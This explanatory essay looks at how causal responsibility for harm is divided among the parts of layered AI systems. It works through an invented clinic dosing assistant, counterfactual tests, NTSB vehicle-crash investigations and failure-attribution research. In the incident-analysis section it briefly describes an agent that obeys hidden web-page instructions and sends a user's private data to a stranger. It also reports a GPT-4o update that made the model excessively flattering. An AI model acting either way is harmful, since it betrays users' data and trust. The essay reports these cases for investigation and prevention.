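# Apportioning causal responsibility for harm among the components of layered AI systems

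## Layered AI systems and what a causal share could mean

A layered AI system is a product in which a foundation model works with other software and often with people. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, usually made by one company, that other companies build into their products. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and handles its output. The harness may add a system prompt (standing instructions that users normally don't see), a retriever that looks up documents, filters that block some inputs or outputs, and a step at which a human reviewer approves the result. The model and each of these additions are components, meaning separable parts whose behaviour can differ while the rest of the system stays fixed.

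After a harm, investigators have to find out which components caused it, and often somebody also wants a number for how much each one contributed. Causal shares divide the harm, or the risk of it, among the components under a stated rule. For instance, the model might account for 40 per cent of an overdose. It is hard to say what such a figure means, partly because of how companies put these systems together.

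### From supplier to user

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) uses a customer service chatbot as its typical case. One organisation provides the foundation model and another hosts it. A client developer adds safety guardrails and company knowledge, and the user's own settings and history also shape the answers. The full chain is longer. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) extracted relationships from over 13,000 public documents and found about 9,700 organisations, from chip makers and cloud companies through data suppliers and model providers to application builders and the businesses that use the applications. Most of these organisations will not matter to an inquiry into one wrong answer. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) points out that some actors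 provide only supporting services that do not meaningfully affect the outcome.

The calculations below use an invented example in which a clinic has an AI assistant that proposes drug doses. The assistant has three relevant components, and a different company runs each.

| Component | Who runs it | What that company can see |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever (R): finds the dosing sheet for the drug | The vendor that sells the assistant; the clinic uploads the sheets | The document store, the search results, and whatever passes through the harness |
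| Model (M): drafts a dose from the sheet and the patient's record | A model supplier, over the internet | The input it receives and the draft it returns |
| Dose filter (G): should stop any dose that is unsafe for the patient | A medical-safety company | The draft dose and the patient's record, but not how the draft arose |

To keep the arithmetic clean, the staff give whatever dose the filter passes, so there is no human reviewer to account for.

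The boundaries between components depend on who is describing the system. The model supplier sees R as a single component that delivers text, while the vendor sees at least two, a document store and a search engine. An outdated sheet could come from either, if the clinic never uploaded the new one or the search ranked the old one first. Neumann and Singh make the same observation about content-moderation services, which look like one component to an outside auditor and several to the developers who run them.

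Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what each party can see the "accountability horizon". An actor generally knows whom it deals with directly, perhaps also whom those partners deal with, and little beyond. Model suppliers may not know what their customers use the model for, and customers typically have no access to the model and little information about its training and testing. Usually no single actor controls the whole chain, and the chain can change from one request to the next because the output of one component may decide which component runs after it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds a commercial reason for this limited visibility: companies keep knowledge of risks to themselves, most likely to protect confidential information, so users are not warned.

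Several companies in a chain may each add a system prompt, and each sees only its own. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Kirsten and colleagues (2025) gave six commercial models the same demographic fact about a user, either in the system prompt ("You are talking to a ...") or in the user's message ("I am a ..."). They then asked for descriptions of various social groups and measured the range of negative sentiment across audiences. When the audience was named explicitly, the range was wider under the system prompt for five of the six models, by as much as 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet; for GPT-4o mini there was practically no difference. Newer models have since replaced all six, so the sizes of these differences may not hold for current models. Whatever the size, a company that notices such a bias in its product cannot tell whether its own prompt, another company's, or the combination produced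 it.

### Three questions inside the word "responsible"

Suppose the clinic's assistant proposes an overdose and a patient comes to harm. "Who is responsible?" could be asking what caused the harm, who fell short of a standard, or who must pay. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, separate these meanings with a scheme that they adapt from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. Causal responsibility means only that an actor was a cause of the event, and it need not be the sole or the most important one. Role-responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position, and it supplies the standard that somebody may have missed. Legal liability concerns punishment and compensation. (They also treat moral responsibility separately, as a matter of who can rightly be called to answer and who deserves blame.)

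The answers can differ in any given case. The model supplier may have skipped a safety test that would have found nothing relevant, and so fallen short without causing the harm. The clinic may have uploaded every sheet on time and still have started a chain of events that led to harm. Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary but never sufficient for liability, with a complication for employers who are liable for the acts of their staff. They also hold, in line with the standard legal view, that an AI system cannot owe legal duties or be liable. "The model's share" can therefore refer only to its causal contribution. Any money owed for the model's part would be owed by the supplier, and working out that debt from the causal share takes legal rules that no causal analysis contains.

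Some institutions avoid the word "cause" to prevent this confusion. Porter and colleagues cite guidance in which NHS England advises patient-safety investigators not to use the word at all, because readers associate it with blame. They think this is a mistake, which seems right, since investigators have to discuss causes to explain how an injury came about.

Conflating the questions does the most damage to whoever was closest to the harm. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle under automated control killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The safety driver had been negligent, and she was the only party held liable, since the company settled with the family and prosecutors found it not criminally liable. Porter and colleagues call someone in her position a "liability sink". *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023) raises the same concern about human operators who absorb the blame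 for outputs they did not create and may not understand. One of the systems it analyses is a tool that helps clinicians predict further illness in patients with type 2 diabetes.

### One harm or a tendency to harm

Even the purely causal question has two versions, which philosophers call type causation and token causation. In *Designing Accountable Systems*, Kacianka and Pretschner (2021) illustrate them with a car crash. "Texting while driving causes accidents" is a claim about type causation, true with some probability across many drivers. "Did Alice cause the crash?" is a question about token causation, which concerns a single event and needs a definite answer.

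A component's share of the risk of harm can differ from its share of one particular harm. For example, a translation tool might garble one request in a million, while a filter misses one unsafe answer in twenty. Over a year and thousands of customers, the filter will probably contribute to far more harms. But if the tool garbled the request in a particular case and the filter never received the answer, the tool is part of the explanation for that harm and the filter's miss rate is irrelevant. Failure statistics are evidence for the share of risk, while the share of a single harm requires a trace, the ordered record of what each component received and produced in that run. Kacianka and Pretschner connect the two kinds of share by taking a general causal model and filling in the facts of the particular case.

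### The but-for test

The usual test of whether something caused a particular event is whether the event would have happened without it. By this test, a component's failure is a cause of the harm if the harm would not have happened without that failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces the idea to David Hume and its modern form to David Lewis. For two distinct events *c* and *e* that both occurred, *e* causally depends on *c* if and only if *e* would not have occurred had *c* not occurred.

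Lewis holds the past fixed up to about the moment of the change, so investigators who ask what would have happened with a correct dosing sheet should leave the patient's record and the clinician's request as they were, and let only later events differ. He also adapts his account to chancy events. This matters for AI systems because many models generate text partly at random, so the same input can yield a safe dose on one run and an unsafe one on the next. In this version, *c* is a cause of *e* if the chance of *e* would have been much lower without *c*. A failure that raised the risk of an overdose from 2 to 60 per cent therefore counts as a cause, even though an overdose might have happened without it.

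Now to the clinic's first incident, with chance left out. The current dosing sheet gives 100 mg for the drug, and the standing rule is to halve the dose for a patient whose kidneys work poorly. This patient's do, and any dose above 60 mg will do harm. R supplies an outdated sheet that lists 200 mg. M does not apply the kidney rule, so its draft is 200 mg. G should stop anything above the patient's limit and lets the draft through. Writing each letter for the failure of that component, the structure is

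harm = (R or M) and G.

Correcting the failures one at a time, and then R and M together, gives these results.

| What changes | Draft dose | Harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (what actually happened) | 200 mg | Yes |
| R supplies the current sheet | 100 mg | Yes |
| M halves the dose | 100 mg | Yes |
| G stops unsafe doses | 200 mg, but the patient never receives it | No |
| R supplies the current sheet and M halves the dose | 50 mg | No |

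Only G passes the but-for test. The vendor can truthfully say that a correct sheet alone would not have saved the patient, and the model supplier can say the same about the kidney rule. But if both had been correct, the draft would have specified a safe 50 mg and the filter's failure would have done no harm. Concluding that the filter alone caused the overdose would repeat the mistake of the liability sink, this time with software as the last safeguard between the error and the patient.

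### When two failures each suffice

The problem in the clinic example is overdetermination. Two failures were each enough to make the dose unsafe, so neither passes the test alone. A related problem is preemption, in which one cause produces the outcome before another can. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, so Billy's hits nothing. Suzy's throw also fails the test, because the bottle would have broken without it, but clearly Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not.

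Which pattern applies depends on the facts of the incident. In the first incident, the 200 mg draft contains both errors, the old figure and the missing halving, so both failures reached the patient. If M had disregarded the sheet and produced an unsafe figure from its training data, the outdated sheet would have been like Billy's rock, dangerous but irrelevant to this overdose. The final dose could be the same in both cases, so telling them apart would require the trace.

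Porter and colleagues recommend the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set") for causes that the but-for test misses. A failure counts as a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that was enough for the harm and would not have been enough without that failure. R and G together suffice, and G alone does not, so R is a cause. M is a cause for the same reason, and G qualifies through either pair. The investigator still has to check that each failure took effect. Otherwise Billy's throw would also count as a cause, because it would have been enough without Suzy's. Causal modellers reach a similar verdict by letting the analyst hold other variables at values they did not actually have. If M had halved the dose, for example, R's failure would have made the difference between 50 and 100 mg.

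Lewis set such cases of symmetrical overdetermination aside as a poor test for any theory of causation, because people's judgements about them are unclear. The NESS test determines only whether something is a cause, so it counts R, M and G as causes but doesn't measure how much each contributed, as a causal share would have to.

If the harm is described more exactly, as "a dose of 200 mg" rather than "an unsafe dose", all three failures pass the but-for test, because correcting any one of them would have prevented that dose. Lewis declined to describe events this exactly as a general policy, since doing so turns almost anything into a cause. If a poison works more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner becomes a cause of that exact death. For the clinic, the more exact description is legitimate if 200 mg injures the patient more than 100 mg would. But then the investigators are explaining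 how bad the injury was, and their report should say so.

### Compared with what?

The meaning of "without the failure" depends on what takes the failure's place. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Suzy steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill from an allergy. The theft made her ill compared with leaving the shop empty-handed, but not compared with paying for the same cake. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer concludes that causation relates four things: *c* rather than *c\** caused *e* rather than *e\**. A causal question has a factual answer once the alternatives are specified, but may have no single answer before then.

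For an AI component, the alternative is its reference behaviour. Suppose that R had supplied the current sheet, so that M's effect is visible. M's specification requires it to halve the dose, so compared with the specification, M's failure turns a safe 50 mg into a harmful 100 mg. If the previous version of the model also left out the kidney rule, M made no difference compared with that version. A rival model that declines to give doses would have prevented the overdose but left the patient without a recommendation, which may be another kind of harm. Each comparison is reasonable for some purpose. A supplier investigating whether an update broke something would compare M with the previous version, while a hospital choosing between products would compare it with the rival.

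The choice of reference behaviour often introduces a standard for what should have happened. If a gardener fails to water the flowers and they die, people say that the gardener's neglect killed them. Hardly anyone lists the Queen as a cause, though she did not water them either, because watering them was the gardener's job. Comparing a model with its specification likewise builds part of the answer about who fell short into the causal finding. This is no reason to avoid specifications, but a causal share is incomplete without its reference behaviour. Two experts who report different shares for the same model may simply have compared it with different things.

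### Effects that accumulate

Scholars of AI supply chains also object to studying the model by itself, because components change one another's inputs and behaviour, and the effects build up along the chain. Neumann and Singh call this a "cascade". In their example, an employee tells a workplace mental-health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies the combined text as a mental-health crisis, a model writes a response to that crisis, and a passing complaint ends up as a formal report. An audit that gave the model the same input and judged its reply might well find nothing wrong.

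They argue that audits of the finished application have the opposite weakness. Such an audit may register the bad outcome without showing which interaction produced it, and it can miss components that run only under certain conditions. Cobbe and colleagues add that statistical guarantees about separate components may not hold for the combined system. These arguments rest mostly on examples and do not establish how often such harms occur. The *Position is Power* experiment supports one part of the argument with measurements, since moving a fact from one prompt to another changed what the models wrote.

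Suppose the clinic's supplier repairs M and an auditor confirms that it now halves every dose correctly. With the outdated sheet and the leaky filter still in place, the patient still receives 100 mg and is harmed. Whether M works or fails changes the outcome in only one of the four possible states of R and G, the one in which R works and G fails. Whether G works or fails changes the outcome in three of the four possible states of M and R. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes the legal difficulty of proving each company's proportional contribution when separate companies supply the data, train the model, fine-tune it and deploy it. In a system like the clinic's, M's contribution depends on what R and G were doing, so any rule that turns it into a percentage has to specify which of their states to count.

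## Opening the investigation: evidence, timeline and organisational causes

The clinic example started from three known failures, but real investigators start with an injured patient and a dose, and they have to find the failures before anyone can argue about shares of responsibility. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, has done this for several crashes of software-controlled vehicles. Most of its procedure also applies to a dosing assistant.

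### From the harm to a list of suspects

Investigators first write down exactly which harm they are explaining, before they look at the records. In the clinic, the but-for test showed that "the patient received more than 60 mg" and "the patient received 200 mg" have different causes. Someone who had already seen the records could therefore choose the description that shifts blame onto a particular component.

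Then they secure the records of that run, including inputs, outputs, versions and settings, from every company that holds any. The clinic's investigators would need to send separate requests to the clinic, the vendor, the model supplier and the filter company, because none of them holds the whole trace. Records can be lost if the investigation starts late. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio, Texas, about two weeks after it happened, from the driver's post on an online forum, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). A wrecked car keeps its crash data on board, but a hosted AI service may delete its logs on a schedule.

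The NTSB obtains much of its evidence by making companies parties to the investigation. In one case, it named Ford and the San Antonio police as parties. In its inquiry into a driverless Waymo car that struck a student, the parties are Waymo and the Santa Monica police. But often only the manufacturer can read the data, so investigators depend on a company with an interest in the result.

Once the records are safe, investigators list each component and the version that was running at the time of the incident. For the clinic, this means the dosing sheet, the search settings, the model, every system prompt and the filter's rules. Hosted models need particular care because a supplier can update one without the customer changing anything, so a later test may use a different model from the one that drafted the dose.

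The timeline uses a single clock for all the records. Each entry lists what a component received, what it produced, when, and which record supports the entry. Where two companies recorded the same event, investigators can check one record against the other. The timeline should show any gaps in the records, because it is easy to write a coherent account that hides them.

The next step is to list the rival explanations and the evidence that would distinguish them. In June 2026 a Tesla ran into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that he had the self-driving software on. The NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Condon's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). Reuters' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (2026) describes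 those findings as preliminary. Video of a car speeding into a house could fit either explanation, that the software was driving or that the driver had overridden it, but the pedal record distinguishes them. In the clinic example, M may have failed to apply the kidney rule, or the patient's record may have held an old test result, leaving M without information about the kidney problem.

Finally, investigators look for the decisions that made the failures possible. They ask whose job it was to withdraw old dosing sheets, whether anybody had tested the filter on patients with poor kidney function, and whether the contract between the vendor and the model supplier settled which of them would make sure the dose was halved. They have to find the answers in contracts, test reports, emails and interviews, because a trace doesn't contain them.

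### The Tempe crash, layer by layer

Investigators applied this full process to the March 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. She was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds before impact from the car's data.

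| Seconds before impact | What the driving software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg; the software labelled her a vehicle, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Lidar (laser ranging) labels switched between "other" and "vehicle"; the software predicted an object standing still or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | New label, "bicycle"; predicted first as standing still, then as moving along the next lane |
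| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's lane; the software planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | "Bicycle", fully in the car's path; the software recognised an emergency and began to suppress braking |
| 0.2 | Suppression ended; an alert sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator took the steering wheel, at 39 mph |

Uber's perception software predicted where an object would go partly from its past positions and partly from a typical goal for that kind of object. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the past positions, so it tracked a person for several seconds without recognising that they were crossing the road. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had reason to expect such crossings, because it trained its operators to watch for them and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

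The braking rules then used up most of the remaining time. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency the system delayed braking for one second, which gave it time to check for a false alarm and gave the operator time to take over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. Afterwards the system would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision completely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

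The car, a Volvo, had factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because its radars and Uber's used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an obvious interest in the result, but Thatcham Research in Britain also tested a standard Volvo on a closed course with a dummy, and the car either stopped in time or slowed a great deal. In a simulation Uber ran, its software from six months after the crash identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time.

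The safety driver, or operator, was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone, and looked up about one second before the impact. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its log contained no interaction near that time. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond.

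Uber had removed the second person from its test cars about five months earlier. It had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely reviewed the video. Its self-driving division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. Arizona did not require companies to submit a safety plan before testing self-driving cars with a person inside.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight, as contributing factors.

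Several failures probably pass the but-for test here, whereas only one did in the clinic's first incident. An attentive operator would likely have avoided the crash or made it less severe, and so would Volvo's automatic braking or Uber's later software, if the simulations are right. Yet the statement of causes omits the driving software, and the finding about Volvo's braking is only that switching it off increased the risks of testing on public roads. That is a claim about type causation, while the finding about the operator concerns this crash. The evidence looks about as strong for the braking as for the operator, so the difference in wording is hard to justify on causal grounds. The wording also puts the person closest to the harm first, in a report that is mainly about the company's safety culture.

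### Four ways to analyse the same facts

Safety researchers have developed several methods for turning a timeline into causes. Applying them to Tempe shows how much the method affects the answer.

The simplest method is the *five whys*, which Toyota made famous. The analyst asks why the harm happened, then why that happened, and so on for about five rounds. The car hit Herzberg because it did not brake. It did not brake because the software recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds ahead and then suppressed braking. The software recognised the danger so late because it had kept discarding her tracking history. This chain ends with the software's designers. But an analyst who starts with "the operator wasn't looking" will follow the causes through the phone and the unwatched video to Uber's managers. Both chains are accurate, and the method gives no reason to choose between them. An analyst who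 follows only one will miss causes that acted together.

The *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (HFACS), which is common in aviation, has fixed categories at four levels: unsafe acts, their preconditions, supervision and organisational influences. Analysts start with the unsafe act and work back to the organisation. For Tempe, the unsafe act is watching the phone, and complacency about the automation is a precondition. The unreviewed video belongs under supervision and the missing safety department under organisational influences. The categories help analysts look beyond the operator, but the analysis still starts from what a person did wrong. The perception software is therefore classified as part of the operator's working environment, even though it was doing the driving.

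Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, designed *AcciMap* to cover the hierarchy from government to the physical event. Analysts draw the levels as horizontal bands, place decisions and events in them, and draw arrows from each to whatever it influenced. An AcciMap of Tempe would have Arizona's permissive rules near the top, and Uber's decisions about the second operator and Volvo's brakes in the middle. The software's changing labels and the operator's glances would sit near the bottom, with arrows converging on the impact. Unlike the five whys, an AcciMap can show several causes leading to one event. The arrows show only that one thing influenced another, not by how much.

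Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, took a different starting point in her *Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes* (STAMP). She treats safety as a problem of control. Controllers, whether people or software, act on a process according to their picture of its state, and they update that picture through feedback. An accident means that the controls failed to keep the system within safe limits, which can happen even when every part works as designed. Her investigation method, *Causal Analysis based on System Theory* (CAST), has five parts:

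1. Define the system, the hazard and the limits that should have prevented it, and set out the events.
2. Draw the control structure: who or what controls what, and with which feedback.
3. For each controller, work out why its actions were inadequate, and why they seemed reasonable at the time.
4. Look for flaws in the structure as a whole, such as poor communication or a gradual drift towards risk.
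5. Recommend changes.

This fits Tempe better than a search for broken parts, because the driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Its picture of the road was wrong, and it followed its braking rules. CAST also directs attention to the one-second suppression period. Uber's design relied on the operator to act during that second but gave her no signal that it had started. That flaw lies in the connection between the software and the operator, so neither "software error" nor "human error" describes it well. In an AI product, the equivalent might be a model that relies on a filter to catch unsafe doses when the filter's makers assumed the model had already applied the kidney rule.

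HFACS has the most evidence on whether different analysts reach the same findings, because its fixed categories make agreement easy to count. The results are mixed. Olsen and Shorrock, in *Evaluation of the HFACS-ADF safety classification system* (2010), had air traffic controllers classify incidents with an Australian military version and found too little agreement for the results to be reliable. Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, in *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (2015), reviewed the published tests and judged most of them acceptable. Wiegmann and Shappell devised HFACS, so their verdict calls for some caution. AcciMap and CAST leave more to the analyst's judgement about what to include and where to stop, so I expect agreement to be harder to reach with them.

 

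One precaution is to keep the timeline separate from its interpretation, as the NTSB does with its factual and analysis chapters. Two teams can then agree that nobody watched the video, even if they disagree about whether to classify this under "supervision" or "organisation".

### Adapting the methods to AI agents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts this tradition to AI systems that use tools and act on a user's behalf. It puts the agent where HFACS puts the pilot and sorts the causes of an incident into three kinds.

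*System factors* are features of the agent that stay the same between uses. They include training data, human feedback, training methods, the system prompt and the harness. *Contextual factors* are specific to a particular use. They include an unclear task, a tool that is unavailable or has too much access, and missing, false or malicious information. *Cognitive errors* are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. System and contextual factors produce these errors, which are the causes closest to the harm.

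Suppose an agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and sends a user's private data to a stranger. The malicious page is a contextual factor, and the harness's failure to screen it is a system factor. The agent's cognitive error was to follow the page's instructions instead of the user's. Each factor also has a different possible repair, such as blocking the site or screening inputs better.

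In the clinic case, the outdated sheet is a contextual factor for M, and leaving out the kidney rule is a cognitive error. A system factor may have contributed to that error, perhaps a system prompt that never mentioned the rule. The filter's miss resembles an example of a system factor given by Ezell and colleagues, a security scanner that overlooks some malicious instructions. Since one failure can involve all three kinds of factor, and one component can contribute several, counting factors will not give each component's causal share. Ezell and colleagues accept that the line between system and context can blur, and advise analysts to choose whichever category helps them find a remedy. That approach is sensible for prevention but would be a poor basis for deciding how much each party should pay.

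The framework is a proposal for generating hypotheses. Testing them requires access to activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools, and even full access may not reveal the cause. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company suspected that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together caused the problem. OpenAI had all its internal records and could still only suspect this interaction, so an outside investigator should not expect to find a single responsible change.

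### Two crashes with thinner records

Ordinary products usually carry much less recording equipment than Uber's test car did, as the NTSB's March 2026 report on two Ford crashes illustrates. In San Antonio and Philadelphia in early 2024, Ford Mustang Mach-E cars hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, killing three people in all. Both cars were in hands-free mode, using Ford's BlueCruise system, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises.

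In San Antonio, the module that should have stored the car's sensor data recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that it had lost power. US rules require certain data from the airbag module but none about driving automation. Investigators therefore pieced the sequence together from the airbag module, data that the car had transmitted to Ford, and the driver-monitoring camera's records, which Ford had to decrypt. Those records covered only the last five seconds. The Philadelphia car did store its sensor data, but only for the two seconds before impact, which was too short to show when the car ahead had swerved out of the way. It also recorded that the system had requested a collision warning, but not whether the driver received one.

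The driver-monitoring data also changed the method. In Tempe, investigators had judged the operator's glances from video. The Ford records contained the car's own classification of where each driver was looking, and that classification was part of what had gone wrong. The San Antonio driver looked at the road for a total of one second or less during the final five seconds, yet the system rated him attentive with medium to high confidence. A glance of 0.2 seconds was enough to reset its distraction timer. In Philadelphia, the system registered the driver's gaze as forward for the full five seconds, while a still image showed her holding what looked like a phone in front of her. Investigators who relied on the system's labels would have concluded that both drivers were paying attention. Similarly, an AI filter's log entry of "safe" is evidence of what the filter decided, not of whether the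 dose was safe.

The NTSB also had weaker evidence about what would have happened otherwise, so its claim was more cautious than Volvo's 17 out of 20. It inferred the expected performance from the tests that safety organisations used when Ford built the cars, all at much lower speeds. It did not test whether comparable systems could detect a stationary car at night at highway speed. It concluded that the crashes were likely beyond what the collision-avoidance systems could handle. For Philadelphia, it added that the systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the damage if the car had been travelling at the 45 mph limit.

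Even so, the stated causes refer more directly to the product than they did in Tempe. Both probable causes include driver distraction and overreliance on the automation, and Philadelphia's also includes alcohol. But the San Antonio statement also lists the system's inability to detect and respond to the stopped car as a contributing factor. The Philadelphia statement includes Ford's poor integration of its speed controls, which let the car travel about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. Two reports are too few to establish a change of policy, but they give suppliers reason to expect that investigators will name their design choices.

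### Causes without percentages

The NTSB did not give any of these findings a percentage share of responsibility. It does not assign fault or liability, and federal regulations define its investigations as "fact-finding proceedings with no formal issues and no adverse parties". It investigates to prevent future accidents, and percentages would add little to that. After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, which was worth doing whatever share of the crash was due to the braking being off.

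Causal shares can also add up to more than 100 per cent. If an attentive operator, Volvo's brakes and better software would each have prevented the crash, then each failure accounts for all of it under the but-for test, and the shares total 300 per cent. Reducing the total to 100 requires a rule for dividing the overlap, which further evidence about the crash would not provide.

Safety investigators also argue that people speak more freely when nobody is assigning blame. The cases here offer limited support. Uber's operator gave an account that the tablet's log contradicted, and the NTSB interviewed neither Ford driver. Police were also investigating, so an NTSB promise not to assign blame could not have removed the drivers' legal risk. The argument is stronger for companies. Uber supplied a detailed dataset and Ford decrypted its own records, and both might have been less forthcoming if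 the investigation had produced a numerical share of responsibility that opposing lawyers could use.

Victims and insurers can fairly object that they are left without an answer when investigators decline to assign numerical shares of responsibility. Someone has to pay for the injury, and when several companies contributed, their insurers have to divide the payment. If the investigators with the best access to the evidence don't set the shares, a jury or a negotiation will do so with less information. Even without numbers, the NTSB's sequence of probable, contributing and further contributing causes looks like a ranking, and readers may take it for a rough set of shares though it comes with no rule for calculating them.

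The objection is a good reason for somebody to calculate shares, but not necessarily for safety investigators to do it. US law bars the NTSB's accident reports from civil damages suits, but courts can receive the separate factual reports that its investigators write. A claimant can give an expert the timeline and technical data from those reports and ask them to calculate shares using an explicit rule. People harmed by an AI assistant rarely have equivalent reports. Ezell and colleagues point out that contributions to AI incident databases are voluntary and usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning. A claimant's expert may therefore have to start with whatever traces the companies kept.

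## Finding the failing step by reading the trace

An expert with a trace usually starts by reading it to find the step where the run went wrong. Researchers call this failure attribution. The result names a component and a step, such as "the model, when it drafted the dose". Reading long traces is slow, so a language model often does it instead. Most of the research concerns multi-agent systems, in which several model-driven agents with different roles, such as a planner, a web searcher and a programmer, pass work to one another. These studies mostly examine failed test tasks rather than injuries, but the same procedures apply to a dosing assistant.

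### Reading procedures

A human reader compares what each component received with what it produced. Kim and colleagues (2026) hired three experts to do this for *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. For every step, the experts recorded whether it helped to cause the failure and, if so, why and what the agent should have done instead. Recording what the agent should have done requires the expert to state a reference behaviour, which a finding of fault alone leaves out.

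Comparing inputs with outputs also distinguishes a component that made an error from one that passed it on. In an example from *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), agents looked for the two birthplaces of US presidents that lie farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but a later agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the final answer repeated the mistake. In the clinic's first incident, M passed on R's outdated figure and added an error of its own in the same output.

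An investigator can use a language model to find the failing step in several ways. In the *all-at-once* procedure, the investigator gives the model the whole trace and asks for the agent and the step. In the *step-by-step* procedure, the investigator shows the model one step at a time, asks after each whether the error has occurred, and stops at the first yes. In *binary search*, the investigator asks which half of the trace contains the error, discards the other half, and repeats the question on what remains. For a trace of 29 steps, all-at-once takes one question, step-by-step takes up to 29, and binary search takes about five. Step-by-step reading keeps each question small, but the model has to judge a step before it can see whether a later one repaired the damage. In binary search, one early wrong answer permanently discards the failing step.

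### Which step counts as the failing one

All of these procedures need a rule for what counts as the failing step. The most common rule applies the but-for test to single steps and picks the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. Let Z = 1 if a run succeeds and Z = 0 if it fails. In a failed run, step *t* is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct action, keeping every earlier step and letting the run continue would give Z = 1. The failing step is the smallest such *t*.

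Another rule is to find the step at which the failure became inevitable, which is how *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) frames diagnosis. A reader may also name, as the failing step, the check that should have caught an earlier error. *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey by Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), describes a classification that treats failed verification as a separate class, alongside poor system design and poor coordination between agents.

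The clinic example shows how much depends on this choice. The table applies each rule to the first incident and to the variation in which R supplied the current sheet.

| Labelling rule | R, M and G all fail | R works; M and G fail |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest error whose correction would have prevented the harm | Filter | Model |
| Step after which the harm was inevitable | Filter | Filter |
| Check that should have caught an earlier error | Filter | Filter |

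When R works, correcting M alone would have made the dose safe, so the model is at fault under the earliest-error rule. But the filter could still have stopped the draft, so the harm became inevitable only when G let the draft through. On the same facts, then, the filter is at fault under the point-of-no-return rule. A model supplier whose drafts are always checked by somebody else's filter would never be at fault under that rule, as long as the filter could have stopped them.

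In the original incident, even the earliest-error rule skips two earlier errors, because correcting R or M alone still leaves a dose of 100 mg. A reader could easily name R by mistake, assuming that M would have halved the dose if it had seen the right sheet. Applying the rule requires knowing what would have happened after the correction, which a person or model who only reads the trace has to imagine.

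### From Who&When to the 2026 results

Who&When (2025) was the first benchmark for this task. It contains 184 failed runs in which human annotators marked the responsible agent and the earliest decisive error. Software assembled the agent teams for 126 of the runs, which average nine steps. The other 58 come from a hand-built team and average 29 steps. The original experiments found the decisive step in 25.5 per cent of the runs with software-assembled teams and 8.8 per cent of those with the hand-built team. *AgenTracer* (2026) put the accuracy of the reasoning models of its time at generally below 10 per cent. It also introduced a small model, trained for the task, that beat much larger general-purpose ones.

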